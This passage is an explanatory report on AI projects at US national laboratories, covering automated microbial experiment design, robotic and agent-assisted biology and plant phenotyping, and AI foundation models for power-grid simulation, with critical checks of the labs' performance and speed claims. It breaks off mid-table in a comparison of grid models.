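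After nine days, 90% of BacterAI's predictions were accurate, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI could run a million microbial experiments per year* (2023). BacterAI worked out most of the feeding rules in fewer than 4,000 experiments, which covered less than 0.4% of the possible diets. It could skip so many because one result often helps predict the outcome of thousands of other diets. For example, if a species repeatedly fails to grow without arginine, the program can ignore every diet that lacks it, which is half of the million.

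The method is reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train programs that play chess and Go. The program makes a move and uses the outcome to choose the next one. A simulated game responds in milliseconds, but bacteria need hours to grow. Jensen's group found the robotics harder to build than the AI. In 2020 the group could run 300 experiments a day, and reaching 10,000 took a year of improvements, according to *BacterAI*, an account by the university's data science institute, MIDAS. The group has since run more than a million experiments. It is now building an open dataset of 1,000 microbes, each grown in 1,000 conditions.

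Microbiologist Bram Stone and computational scientist Joonhoon Kim at PNNL wanted to find growth boundaries, the points at which a microbe stops growing. A yes-or-no model can show that a bacterium grows with salt in the medium, but not how much salt stops it. So Stone and Kim changed the algorithm to work with concentrations, such as 1, 2 or 3 grams in 10 litres, as PNNL (2026) explained in a feature on 18 March.

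The change makes the search much larger. Stone planned to vary 13 factors. If each were either present or absent, there would be 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations. With five levels each, there would be 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, and with six levels, about 13 billion. PNNL did not give the number of levels, but it put the total at several billion, which would fit five or six.

Nobody can test that many combinations, so the program does most of its searching in simulation. It raises the amount of an ingredient in small steps until it predicts that growth will stop. If it predicts that a bacterium will grow with 6 grams of salt but not with 7, the robots test concentrations around that point, and the measured growth is used to correct the model. If the cells are still growing at 8 grams, the next simulation has to cover higher concentrations.

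Juarez-Vargas, Kim and colleagues report in *BacterAI* that PNNL has tried making the predictions with a neural network and with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. This margin is useful for choosing experiments, because testing a mixture with a very uncertain prediction can improve the model more than testing one it already predicts well. Juarez-Vargas also built a dashboard so that scientists in other disciplines could use the program, and worked on a model that predicts a microbe's growth from its genome.

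### From 300 experiments to 20,000

The PNNL version is meant to work in batches. The program generates many thousands of possible experiments from the 13 factors, simulates them and keeps 300. A robot prepares these on 12 plates of 96 wells each. Each plate holds 25 experiments in triplicate, leaving 21 wells for controls. The repeats help distinguish a real effect from an error in filling a well. The plates incubate for two days, and then Stone gives the results to the program, which takes 18 minutes to propose another 300 experiments.

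Stone estimated that researchers could run 900 experiments a week. PNNL says earlier research found that 10,000 to 20,000 experiments are enough to represent a microbe's behaviour accurately, although it does not name that research. At that rate, one microbe would take about 11 to 22 weeks.

Running three batches a week, one after another, would take six days of incubation and leave only one day to prepare and measure all 36 plates, so the system would have to run through weekends. If the batches overlapped, the program would have to design some experiments without the latest results and would learn less from each batch. Two batches a week would be easier, but the same number of experiments would take about 17 to 33 weeks.

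The program chooses each batch in 18 minutes, far less time than a person would need, but incubation takes much longer. Running 20,000 experiments would require 67 batches, which the program would take about 20 hours to choose. Incubation would take 134 days if the batches ran one after another. An AI model that needed half as many experiments could therefore save months, while a faster model would save less than a day.

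Stone and Kim did this work with a Tecan Fluent rather than AMP2. The Fluent is a commercial liquid-handling robot that PNNL installed in 2025 and connected to an incubator and a plate reader. The Predictive Phenomics Initiative, PNNL's own investment in predicting how organisms behave, funds the work and ten other projects. PNNL says the work "aligns with" the Genesis Mission, but that does not mean it resulted from the mission.

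Much of the system was also still a plan in March 2026.

| Part of the work | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Changing BacterAI to handle concentrations | Done |
| Installing the Tecan robot | Done |
| Connecting the program to the robot | Planned for the coming months |
| Running batches with 13 factors | Planned |
| Sending results back to the program automatically | A future goal; Stone was to enter the data himself |
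| Comparing results with yeast grown in 2-litre tanks | Planned for 2026 |
| Releasing the new code | Planned |

A photo caption in the same feature describes the robot as already "paired with AI", but the main text describes the connection as a future step. The main text is probably more reliable because it is more detailed. The loop is not closed as long as Stone has to transfer the results, even if the program chooses every experiment.

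The comparison with larger tanks will be an important test, because microbes that thrive in a tiny well often do worse in an industrial tank, where oxygen and nutrients spread less evenly. Jeff Czajka, another PNNL scientist, grows the yeast *Yarrowia lipolytica*, which companies use to make oils, fuels and flavourings, and is sharing his data with Stone and Kim. If results from the small wells do not predict how his yeast grows in larger tanks, faster screening will mostly produce misleading results.

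Stone and Kim are also studying *Pseudomonas putida*, a hardy soil bacterium that can break down waste and make chemicals. Stone says one strain produces nitrogen as it grows but too much of it kills the strain, so the program will look for the concentration that stops growth. EMSL listed a poster by Stone on the bacterium's "growth frontiers" for a user meeting in Seattle on 3–5 March 2026, so the work had started before PNNL described it in a feature later that month. The feature included no accuracy figure to compare with Michigan's 90%.

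In August, PNNL scientists published a study in which *P. putida* started growing sooner on a mixture of compounds inspired by those that fungi release than on any of the compounds alone (*The Molecular Environment Composition Shapes Substrate Utilization Dynamics Influencing Microbial Growth Phenotype*, 2026). The result is a good reason to search combinations, because a biologist who tested one compound at a time would have missed the effect, but it does not measure how well BacterAI works.

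### The claim about mineral recovery

In April 2026, PNNL announced what would be AMP2's first scientific result. PNNL wrote that in its first two months, the platform had "identified key biological pathways to optimize critical mineral recovery" under preferred laboratory growth conditions. A biological pathway is a series of chemical reactions in a cell. Microbes can use such reactions to release metals from rock, a process called biomining.

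PNNL did not name the pathways, mineral or microbe that AMP2 tested, and it cited no paper or dataset. The sentence before the claim mentions *P. putida* as a promising microbe for biomining, but *P. putida* needs oxygen to grow, and AMP2 is meant to study microbes that live without it. AMP2 may have tested a different species, or PNNL may have used the chamber in some other way, but the announcement does not specify.

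The claim is still plausible in a weak sense. With a machine that can grow hundreds of cultures at a time, scientists could easily find within two months that certain genes or proteins are more active when a microbe dissolves more metal. That would give them a list of candidate pathways, but it would not show that any pathway causes the metal to dissolve, since a cell may just be reacting to the metal around it.

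To provide better evidence, PNNL would first need to name the pathway, the microbe and the metal. It could then show that the microbe recovers less metal when a gene in the pathway is disabled, and that recovery returns when the gene is restored. It would also need controls without microbes, because acid in the growth medium can dissolve some metal by itself. Another laboratory should be able to reproduce the result from the published data and methods.

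Odeta Qafoku and her PNNL colleagues, in EMSL's *Abstract Book of Poster Presentations* (2026), explain that biomining is limited because metals dissolve slowly, researchers know too little about which minerals in mine waste contain them, and the field lacks standard methods. Mine waste also varies from place to place, so a pathway that works well in a microbe's preferred laboratory conditions might do little in real waste.

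### Errors and misuse

At the launch, a reporter asked Wright about hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up. Wright said he was not concerned, because science is based on data and follows rigorous methods. He is partly right, since if a model wrongly predicts that a microbe will grow, the next plate will show the mistake. But a model can also misread a result or describe a step that never happened, and another experiment may not reveal that. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports that an AI model at Ginkgo has already written entries in a laboratory notebook. Such entries are reliable only if someone can check them against the instruments' records.

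A laboratory that carries out experiments on request could reduce the skill a person needs to make a microbe more dangerous. Neither PNNL nor DOE discussed this biosecurity risk in its launch announcement or explained how staff would screen the organisms and DNA that users want to put into AMP2. The competitive proposal process should help, since EMSL will know who the users are and what they intend to do. The engineers who run the machines could also notice and stop a suspicious experiment. Both safeguards would be weaker in fully autonomous work, where the AI may choose conditions that were not in the proposal and no person approves each new batch.

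## Biology across four laboratories: OPAL and its AI models

A biologist who wants a microbe to make a chemical has to find out how fast it grows, choose which genes to change, predict which proteins they will produce and test whether those proteins work. OPAL divides this work among four DOE laboratories, which plan to share their data so that results at one can guide experiments at another. DOE's Office of Science funds OPAL through its programmes for biological and environmental research and for advanced computing.

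| Laboratory | Subject | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | Genomics and microbial design | AI models that link microbes' genes to their functions; connections between models and automated equipment |
| Argonne | Proteins | AI models of protein structure; agents that design proteins; robots to make and test them |
| Oak Ridge (ORNL) | Plants | An automated plant-imaging laboratory and the Frontier supercomputer |
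| PNNL | Microbes and their molecules | The AMP2 robotic laboratory, mass spectrometry, proteomics and metabolomics |

Proteomics measures the proteins in cells on a large scale, and metabolomics measures small molecules such as sugars and acids. A gene can be present but inactive, so both give better evidence of what a cell is doing at a given moment than DNA alone. Kristin Burnum-Johnson leads PNNL's part of OPAL, which includes making these measurements available to the project's AI agents.

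Argonne has the most ambitious plans for robots. In its *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories*, agents design a protein and write a laboratory plan for it. Humanoid robots then insert the protein's gene into cells, get the cells to produce the protein, purify it and test it. Argonne is still prototyping these workflows, and its project page lists no performance figures.

The laboratories describe OPAL's leadership differently. In February, PNNL called it a network "led in part by PNNL", while PNNL's *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL)* describes it as led by DOE. Berkeley Lab lists Paul Adams, its associate director for biosciences, as OPAL's "lead point of contact". That title is vaguer than "director", but none of the other three laboratories lists an equivalent post, so Berkeley probably leads the whole project. PNNL's co-leadership is clearest for OPAL's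 microbial testbed, which PNNL runs with Berkeley.

### Translating between kinds of biological data

OPAL's companion project, Foundational AI Models for Optimizing and Understanding Biological Systems (FAMOUS), is a ModCon seed project that builds AI models for all this data. PNNL sometimes calls it "PNNL's OPAL FAMOUS project", but Berkeley Lab describes it as the work of the whole OPAL team, and Argonne's *ModCon* lists Argonne as a member of the FAMOUS team. PNNL's task is to build one kind of model for mass spectra and another for metagenomes, the mixed DNA of all the microbes in a sample. Chris Oehmen is PNNL's contact for the work.

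The difficulty is that biologists' instruments record very different things. A gene sequence is a string written in four chemical letters and may be thousands of letters long. A mass spectrum is a set of peaks. Each peak's position gives the mass of a molecule or fragment divided by its electric charge, and its height roughly indicates how much was present. A growth curve is a series of readings over time, usually of a culture's cloudiness.

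Suppose a spectrum of proteins from a soil microbe has a peak at 402.2. The peak would fit a protein fragment with two electric charges and seven amino acids: serine, alanine, methionine, proline, leucine, glutamic acid and arginine. These could be in any of 5,040 orders. The instrument can narrow down the order by breaking the fragment up and weighing the parts. But even if a biologist knows the order, 6,912 different DNA sequences could code for the fragment, because most amino acids have more than one code.

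Software usually gets around this by starting from the microbe's genome. It predicts which protein pieces the genome could produce and looks for their masses in the spectrum. This works well for a familiar species but less well for a soil sample, which contains many species that nobody has sequenced. Even a correct match only identifies the protein and doesn't explain why the culture grew slowly, which could be due to that protein, a lack of nitrogen or a cold incubator.

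Developers often connect such data by training a separate model for each kind of record, such as a spectrum, a gene sequence or a growth curve, to convert it into a list of numbers. They adjust the models so that records from the same sample get similar lists and records from unrelated samples get different ones. A biologist can then enter a new spectrum and search for the genes whose lists are closest to the spectrum's. Oehmen has described this kind of exchange as asking a question in the language of a mass spectrometer and getting an answer in the language of genes.

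PNNL plans to "cross train" its models with its partners' models but has not explained how, so FAMOUS may work differently. ORNL already has a comparable model for plants, GPTgp. It puts DNA sequences, gene activity, protein structures and measurements of living plants into one shared space of this kind, so that scientists can choose which genetic changes to test before they start a long field trial.

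Such a model produces only a list of candidates, and the quality of that list depends on having enough matched records. Paramvir Dehal, who leads one of OPAL's shared tasks at Berkeley, said that biology has fewer datasets than other fields and that biologists often organise them very differently. This is a good reason to combine FAMOUS with robotic laboratories. If a robot grows a microbe in 300 conditions and sends part of each culture to a mass spectrometer, it produces 300 matched pairs in one format.

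Oehmen considers finding data in the right format one of the most underappreciated difficulties of training AI for biology. His team is building agents that convert raw readings into a form other agents can use. PNNL expects the finished models and agents to be the "nerve center" that controls OPAL's automated laboratories, but that is still an aim.

A separate DOE award, LAMBDA, deals with the same problem for images of proteins and other molecules. These images come from several DOE facilities, each with its own file formats and descriptions. Berkeley BOP's *LAMBDA* sets out plans for a common data model, standards for describing each image, and tools to check and share the files. Without shared standards, one microscope's files might give the width of a pixel in nanometres and another's in ångströms, which are ten times smaller. A model that ignored the difference would treat the same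 protein as two objects of very different sizes. James Evans is PNNL's contact for LAMBDA.

### Why the fastest growth can be the wrong choice

Oehmen also gave an example of a question that needs several kinds of data. A scientist working alone might look only for the conditions in which a microbe grows fastest. With an agent that has access to more conditions and datasets, the scientist could look for conditions in which growth is both fast and stable enough to withstand a small disturbance.

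In the invented example below, a company can set its tank to one of three temperatures, but the real temperature is often a degree above or below the setting. The figures give the number of times the cells double in a day.

| Setting | Exactly on target | 1°C too warm | 1°C too cool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A would do best in an experiment that tests only the exact settings, but it is close to the temperature at which the microbe starts to fail. On a warm day, cells at A double three times, to 8 times as many, while cells at B double nine times, to 512 times as many. C is the most stable of the three but always slower than B. B is the better choice unless the company can hold the temperature very steady, in which case A is better.

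An agent can find B only if somebody has measured growth near each setting as well as at it, which takes nine experiments here instead of three. The number of extra experiments rises quickly with more factors, so with a dozen to vary, a model that predicts most of the results would be useful. People still have to decide how much speed to give up for stability.

### The 40-day nickel trial

In the only OPAL experiment with published measurements, Rosendo and colleagues used the system in spring 2026 on 360 pennycress plants that Oak Ridge was growing with different amounts of nickel. They all work at Oak Ridge, so their results provide evidence about that laboratory's plant system but little about PNNL's microbes or the FAMOUS models.

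The plants grew in Oak Ridge's Advanced Plant Phenotyping Laboratory, where a conveyor runs day and night, carrying up to 520 trays along a 700-foot track past five imaging stations. Its cameras record colour, heat and chlorophyll fluorescence, among other things. ORNL's *First-of-its-kind automated root imaging platform speeds plant discoveries* describes a later addition that also photographs the roots. The laboratory already took pictures automatically, but scientists still had to turn them into measurements and got results only after an experiment had ended.

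The new system works as follows.

1. Every hour, software prepares the latest images and sends them to Frontier.
2. A vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into small patches and compares them, marks the pixels that belong to the plant.
3. Other software calculates traits such as leaf area and height from the marked pixels and publishes them in a shared data store.
4. A biologist types a question, such as which five plants have the largest leaves. A language model writes a short program to find the answer in the published data.
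5. If the program fails, the model receives the error message and tries to correct the code. The biologist gets the code along with the answer and can check it.
6. If the data store does not contain the answer, the agent works out a plan with the biologist. Frontier processes more images only after the biologist has approved the plan.

The first three steps explain most of the speed, because Frontier has usually measured the plants before anyone asks about them.

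| Request | Response time |
|---|---|
| Greeting | Under 1 second |
| Question about earlier findings | 2–5 seconds |
| Question about published plant data | 3–10 seconds |
| Question about how the system got a result | 3–10 seconds |
| Analysis plan, images already processed | Under 1 minute |
| Analysis plan, eight plants still to process | About 5 minutes |
| Analysis plan, images still to process and Frontier busy | 30 minutes to 2 hours |

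Frontier needs only about ten seconds to process an image. The long waits occur because other scientists' jobs are ahead in the queue.

The trial's best result came on 3 May, when five plants lost more than 30% of their visible leaf area between measurements on the same day. The agent suggested a temporary watering failure and advised checking the water. Technicians watered the plants, and by 11:15 the next morning four had recovered, but the fifth was still declining. Under the old method, nobody would have analysed those images until the experiment ended, and the biologists might have mistaken the effects of water shortage for nickel poisoning.

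Rosendo and colleagues credit the agents with identifying the drop, which slightly overstates the agents' role. In the session they print, the biologist chose the threshold and asked for plants that had lost more than 30% in a day. The agent found the plants, drew the graph and proposed the cause. This was useful help, but people were running the experiment, so it was not yet a closed loop. The session is a representative reconstruction, so it is weak evidence of how often the agent is right.

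It contains two doubtful answers. The agent picked out a plant with a leaf area of 110 square millimetres at a moderate nickel dose and described it as "well above the control plants". But two plants that had received no nickel were in the same top five, and their leaves were less than 3% smaller. A fair test would compare several plants of each genetic line with and without nickel. Later, the biologist asked for the phenotypes of the best plants, and the agent replied "BESC-856", which looks like the name of a plant line rather than a phenotype. A specialist would quickly notice both problems, but a system that adjusted experiments by itself could act on such answers.

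### What the speed figures count

Rosendo and colleagues estimate that their system produces about 100 times more traits per run than the old method and makes analysis about 600 times faster. The old method took a scientist about 12 hours, spread over six days. A 600-fold speedup would cut that to 72 seconds, roughly the time the system needs for one of its harder answers when the images are ready.

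The figure of 600 cannot include all the computing. A full campaign involves roughly 2,000 image-processing runs a day, which at ten seconds each would take about 5.6 hours a day, or more than 220 hours over 40 days. The figure therefore describes how much less time a person spends working or waiting, while the total amount of work has probably gone up. This may well be worthwhile, since computers can run all night and scientists can do other work.

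ORNL's *Transforming biodesign for the nation’s energy and security* reports a much larger reduction in analysis time, from 168 hours to under a minute, a factor of more than 10,000. Since 168 hours is exactly one week, this baseline probably includes nights and weekends, while the 12 hours include only time at work. The 12-hour baseline is better for judging how much labour the system saves.

Neither comparison includes the effort of building the system. Oak Ridge had to train the vision transformer, write the agents and connect them to the greenhouse and Frontier. If this took only one person-year, or about 1,800 hours, the laboratory would need 150 campaigns to recover the time at 12 hours saved per campaign. Run one after another, those campaigns would take more than 16 years. Saved labour is therefore a poor reason to build such a system for one laboratory, though others could reuse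 parts of it. The watering fault is a better argument, because an early answer can rescue an experiment that would otherwise have taken another 40 days to repeat.

The new method adds information because the old one covered only traits that scientists had picked by hand. But measuring 100 times more traits doesn't provide 100 times more knowledge, since many of them overlap. For example, a plant with a larger leaf area will often be taller too. Measuring more traits also produces more false leads. If nickel affected none of 1,000 traits, standard statistical tests with a 5% threshold would still flag about 50 of them, unless the scientists corrected for the number of tests.

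The largest gap is accuracy, because Rosendo and colleagues do not compare the system's measurements with a person's or count the agent's wrong answers. They report that the participating biologists expect to at least double their productivity in campaigns where analysis is the bottleneck. This matches the Genesis Mission's aim, but it is a forecast by people involved in the trial. Twelve hours is only about 5% of a scientist's working time over 40 days, so most of the doubling would have to come from better or earlier decisions.

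### Making chemicals

OPAL's practical goals are to make useful products with living things and to recover critical minerals. The products include commodity chemicals, ingredients for jet fuel, and specialty chemicals that are hard to make in other ways. Douglas Mans of PNNL presents them as an alternative to supply chains that depend on China.

A microbe makes a chemical by taking in food, usually sugar, and passing it through a series of reactions, each with its own protein to speed it up. Biologists can add a gene for a missing step or remove one that diverts material elsewhere. PNNL's protein measurements could be very useful for deciding which gene to work on next. For example, if the protein for the fourth step is scarce and the product of the third is piling up, the biologist knows to work on the gene for the fourth step.

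Growth is a less reliable guide, because a cell uses the same sugar to make the product and to make more cells. Suppose one strain turns 100 grams of sugar into 50 grams of cells and 10 grams of product, while another makes 25 grams of cells and 30 grams of product. A robot that ranked them by growth would choose the first, although the second makes three times as much product. A factory also needs the product to be concentrated enough to separate cheaply, and the strain has to keep working in a large tank. OPAL has published no such production figures, so its contribution to manufacturing has not yet been demonstrated.

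### Recovering minerals with plants and microbes

Plants take up metals with water. Nickel dissolved in the soil enters the roots, often through the same channels that bring in nutrients such as iron, and travels up the stem into the leaves. A grower can then harvest the plants, burn them, and extract the nickel from the ash. Field pennycress is attractive because farmers could grow it as a cover crop, between their main crops, and also sell the oil from its seeds.

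The nickel trial tested only part of this. The images show how well a plant grows in soil with nickel, but not how much nickel the plant contains. Some plants tolerate metals because their roots keep them out, and such a plant could grow well in the greenhouse but be useless for mining. To measure the nickel, scientists have to dry the leaves and analyze them chemically. Rosendo and colleagues describe the trial as a screen for mineral uptake but report no nickel concentrations.

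Botanists usually call a plant a nickel hyperaccumulator if its dried leaves contain more than 1 gram of nickel per kilogram. A field that yielded 5 tonnes of dry plants per hectare would give 5 kilograms of nickel at that concentration, or 50 kilograms at 10 grams per kilogram, before any losses in processing. A tenfold gain in uptake would matter far more to a grower than the differences of 2% or 3% in leaf area among the trial's five largest plants. But the gain would have to persist in fields, where weather and soil vary and the nickel may be harder for roots to reach.

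Oak Ridge also wants to use poplar trees to collect rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. ORNL's *Welcome to the Advanced Plant Phenotyping Laboratory* describes a plan in which agents would study the trees continuously and change their growing conditions without waiting for a person. This would be much more automated than the pennycress trial, in which technicians did the watering. Poplars produce a lot of wood but take years to grow it, so a greenhouse result would take much longer to confirm outdoors.

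Some microbes free metals by releasing acids that dissolve the surrounding mineral, and some make molecules that bind metal atoms and pull them into solution. Others get energy from reactions that break the mineral down. An operator can then collect the liquid and separate the metal from it. Oehmen has also mentioned the possibility of recovering minerals from seawater. PNNL gave no metal yield with its claim about AMP2, so its yield cannot yet be compared with that of existing mining methods.

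Oehmen hopes to combine the two approaches, since plants and microbes can each help the other work better. Microbes around the roots could dissolve metal that the plant cannot reach, and the plant would feed them sugars from its roots. Dissolved metal is easier for a plant to absorb, but it can also poison the plant or wash into groundwater, so an experiment would have to measure the metal in the leaves, the soil and the water that drains away.

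## AI for planning and operating the power grid

A wrong prediction about the power grid can leave a region without electricity, so engineers simulate decisions before making them. The nine laboratories in the Genesis grid project want to use AI to run these simulations much faster. The main difficulty is that a model can be very accurate on average and still miss a critical failure.

### What engineers calculate

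A grid consists of lines and nodes, the points where lines meet power stations, substations or customers. The basic calculation, called power flow, uses the power produced and consumed at each node to find how much each line will carry.

A node cannot store power, so whatever it produces beyond its own demand must leave along its lines:

Gₖ − Dₖ = Σₘ Fₖₘ

Gₖ is the generation at node k, Dₖ is the demand there, and Fₖₘ is the power flowing from k to its neighbour m.

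How the power divides among the lines depends on timing. In an alternating-current (AC) grid, the voltage at every American node rises and falls 60 times a second, but some nodes are slightly ahead of others. Power flows from the nodes that are ahead to those that are behind:

Fₖₘ = (θₖ − θₘ) / xₖₘ

Here θ is the phase angle, a node's position in the AC cycle, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Engineers call this the DC approximation, although it describes an AC grid. It ignores losses and assumes the voltage magnitude is the same everywhere.

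Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use the full AC equation. Leaving out a scaling factor for units, it is:

Sₖ = Vₖ (Σₘ Yₖₘ Vₘ)*

Sₖ is the net power that node k feeds into the grid. Each V is a complex number that combines a voltage's strength and angle, Y describes how easily current passes between nodes, and the star reverses the sign of the imaginary part. S has a real part, which does useful work, and an imaginary part called reactive power, which moves back and forth in every cycle and helps maintain the voltage. Because the voltages multiply one another, a computer has to solve the equation by starting with a guess and improving it step by step.

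Engineers use a related calculation, optimal power flow, to find the cheapest generator settings that keep every line and voltage within its limits. They use another, state estimation, to work out the grid's present condition from incomplete and noisy measurements. Operators forecast demand minutes ahead to balance supply and days ahead to schedule reserves, according to *AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

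### A 3% error on a grid with three nodes

Suppose a power station at A supplies 90 MW to a city at B. One line runs directly from A to B, and two others connect them through a junction at C. All three lines have the same reactance, and each can carry up to 88 MW.

The difference in phase angle between A and B is the same whichever route the power takes. The route through C has two lines and therefore twice the reactance, so it carries half as much power as the direct line.

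| Line | Normal flow | Flow if A–B fails | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 60 MW | 0 | 88 MW |
| A–C | 30 MW | 90 MW | 88 MW |
| C–B | 30 MW | 90 MW | 88 MW |

If the direct line fails, the other route has to carry all 90 MW, which is 2 MW too much. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and protective equipment may disconnect it, which here would black out the city. An operator who knows about the problem can prevent it, for example by paying a more expensive power station in the city to produce at least 2 MW before anything fails.

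An AI model whose prediction is 3% low would put the flow at 87.3 MW, just below the limit, and the operator would do nothing. If the model were exactly right in 999 other cases, its average error over all 1,000 would still be only 0.003%. A model that always predicted 3% too high would have an average error of 3%, but it would predict 92.7 MW here and reveal the overload. It would also raise false alarms for flows between about 85.4 and 88 MW, though these are usually much less harmful than a missed overload. Engineers therefore need to know how often a model misses an overload and how large its worst errors are.

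The model's answer is physically impossible because the city uses 90 MW but receives only 87.3 MW, which leaves 2.7 MW missing. A program can find the error by doing this sum at every node, without knowing the correct flows.

A useful grid model has to satisfy both equations, not just the sum. With all three lines working, a model could predict 50 MW on the direct line and 40 MW through C, which adds up to the required 90 MW. But if each line has a reactance of 1, the angle between A and B would have to be 50 along the direct line and 80 through C, and it can have only one value.

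Planners run the same calculations when a company asks to connect a power station or a large customer. For example, a new 40 MW plant at C would cut the flow on A–C after the failure to 50 MW, but C–B would still have to carry 90 MW, so somebody might have to pay for a stronger line.

Many of these studies are needed because about 2.6 terawatts of generation and storage is waiting to connect, nearly twice what the United States has installed, according to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*. Data centres also added 43.8 gigawatts of load to American utilities in five years, and developers plan another 114.2 gigawatts for 2026–2030, according to S&P figures cited in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026).

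### From 10,000 cases to 50 million

Operators normally run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one component. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, and checking it is the core of contingency analysis. A grid with 10,000 lines has 10,000 single-line losses to check, but about 50 million possible pairs and about 167 billion groups of three.

*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) reports that one power-flow simulation of a 200-node grid takes about 0.02 seconds. At that speed, a single processor could check 10,000 cases in 200 seconds but would need more than 11 days for 50 million. Each case would take longer on a grid with 10,000 lines, which is much larger than the 200-node test grid.

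Single losses are manageable today. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), whose grid covers parts of 15 US states and Manitoba, evaluates about 10,000 contingencies every few minutes, according to Brookhaven Lab. In February, PNNL wrote that operators rely on "firsthand experience and limited data", which understates how much large operators already compute. But to keep up, they often have to use the DC approximation, which leaves out reactive power and voltage magnitude, so a line can look fine even when the voltage at one end is close to collapse.

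When engineers check for combined failures, they can skip most pairs of lines because the two lines are far apart and unlikely to fail together. A storm can take out many components in one area, which makes it harder to skip combinations. In *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid*, Coad (2026) gives this as a reason for using AI, which could analyze combined failures before the storm arrives.

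Planners also have to consider many different hours, because a line that is half empty on a spring night may be full on an August afternoon. A year has 8,760 hours, and testing 10,000 line losses in each one makes 87.6 million cases. PNNL and the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) have already done such work for the National Transmission Planning Study, a multi-year project on the future of the national grid. According to Brookhaven Lab, the study noted that planners had historically relied on a fairly small number of snapshots. The lab expects them to need thousands or millions of cases in sequence. Researchers on the Genesis project expect AI to speed up similar studies considerably, but PNNL has not said how long the original calculations took, so there is no baseline for the claim.

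### The Genesis project and PNNL's part in it

The team plans to prepare more than 200 terabytes of grid data from open and proprietary sources and release a large foundation model, along with agents for planners and operators. The model is to be "physics-informed", meaning its developers build some of the grid's equations into its structure or training.

NLR leads this ModCon seed project, also known as GridAI, with Argonne and Oak Ridge. PNNL is a core technical contributor. Ben Kroposki of NLR heads the team, and Marcelo Elizondo and Xiaoli Duan are PNNL's contacts. Chitra Sivaraman, also a PNNL scientist, connects the team with ModCon's data group, according to a Department of Energy presentation.

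PNNL describes its tasks in general terms. In the three-node example, they might look like this.

| PNNL's task | What it could involve |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Calculating the 90 MW flow so that the AI model can learn from it |
| Validation | Testing the model on line failures that were not in its training data |
| Assurance | Measuring how often it misses an overload, and deciding which uses it is safe enough for |
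| Interpretability | Showing that the warning about C–B comes from the loss of A–B |
| Cybersecurity | Preventing an attacker from altering the city's demand reading or the model itself |

PNNL does not lead the project, but these tasks are important because a utility will want evidence that a model is reliable before using it in a control room.

The team does not appear to have released the model or published tests of it by early December 2026. The project's status is also a little unclear. NLR writes on its Genesis Mission page that it "previously" took part in the AI model teams, but *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, which NLR published in October, describes the lab's work with ModCon on grid models as continuing. The second account is more specific about the grid, so the work has probably not ended.

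PNNL leads a separate, smaller project, which won a Phase I award in July for using AI to improve decisions in "reliable, affordable power system planning and operation". PNNL (2026) published only that one-line description. All Phase I teams have to demonstrate a way of working with AI and rigorously evaluate whether it speeds up or improves the research. A good evaluation of this project would compare decisions made with and without AI on the same grid cases, including some that planners had got wrong.

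### The targets and the three-hour deadline

The Department of Energy's target for the grid challenge is to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%. *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* applies this target to planning, new connections, operations and security, but gives no starting year or measure. The target covers the whole challenge, not just the GridAI model.

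By its reliability target, DOE may mean 10% less time without power, which would be half an hour less a year for a customer who now loses power for five hours. The target can hardly refer to the share of time that customers have power, because this customer already has it 99.94% of the time, and 10% more would exceed 100%.

A 10% cut in cost would be harder to get from faster calculations alone. On two synthetic grids, Kemabonta and colleagues found that generating costs from the DC approximation typically differed from those from the full AC solution by a little over 2%. An operator couldn't save all of that difference, because part of it exists only because the approximation ignores power lost as heat. Most of the 10% would have to come from other decisions, such as building the right lines or connecting cheap power stations sooner.

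As an example of the need for speed, Elizondo said that operators can have as little as three hours to review market data. He did not name the market, but his description fits a day-ahead market, in which companies offer power for each hour of the next day. The operator must then choose a low-cost schedule that keeps the grid running if any one component fails.

If AI made the whole process 20 times faster, three hours would become nine minutes. But if computation takes two of those hours and people spend the other hour reviewing the results, making the computation 100 times faster would cut the total to about 61 minutes, only a threefold gain. To reach DOE's target, operators would have to review far fewer results or review them much faster. They might prefer to keep the three hours and test far more cases, which could do more for reliability.

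### How comparable models have performed

Published results from two other grid foundation models are useful evidence of what the GridAI team can expect, although its model may turn out quite different.

IBM Research built GENCO with Hydro-Québec, ETH Zurich, and Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, explain how they included the physics:

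1. A neural network predicts the voltage and phase angle at every node.
2. Ordinary software uses the AC equations to calculate the resulting line flows and how far each node is from balance.
3. The software feeds these imbalances back into the network, which corrects its prediction.
4. The program repeats the cycle a fixed number of times.

During training, the program penalises the network for differing from a conventional solver's answer and for leaving nodes out of balance, especially in the last few cycles. The feedback covers only the power balance, not the lines' limits.

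GENCO can calculate power flow up to 30 times faster than a conventional AC method, and optimal power flow up to 81 times faster. With all lines working on a standard 118-node grid, its average power imbalance was 0.28% of the average power at a node. This rose to 0.53% after one line was lost and 0.69% after two.

GENCO's worst errors were far larger, often several times the average power at a node. Puech and colleagues did not calculate how many cases had such errors. GENCO also did badly on grids it had not seen in training. Its average imbalance rose from about 0.27 megavolt-amperes, a unit that counts both real and reactive power, on the 118-node grid to about 870 on an unfamiliar 500-node grid. A national model would have to do much better on unfamiliar grids, because utilities' networks differ and keep changing.

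GridSFM, Microsoft's model for optimal power flow, has about 15 million parameters and was trained on 54 grids. Kemabonta and colleagues tested the public version on synthetic grids covering Texas and South Carolina, using 500 scenarios for each. They tested the model as released and after further training on up to 1,000 solved examples from the grid being tested.

| Result | Texas, 2,000 nodes | South Carolina, 500 nodes |
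|---|---|---|
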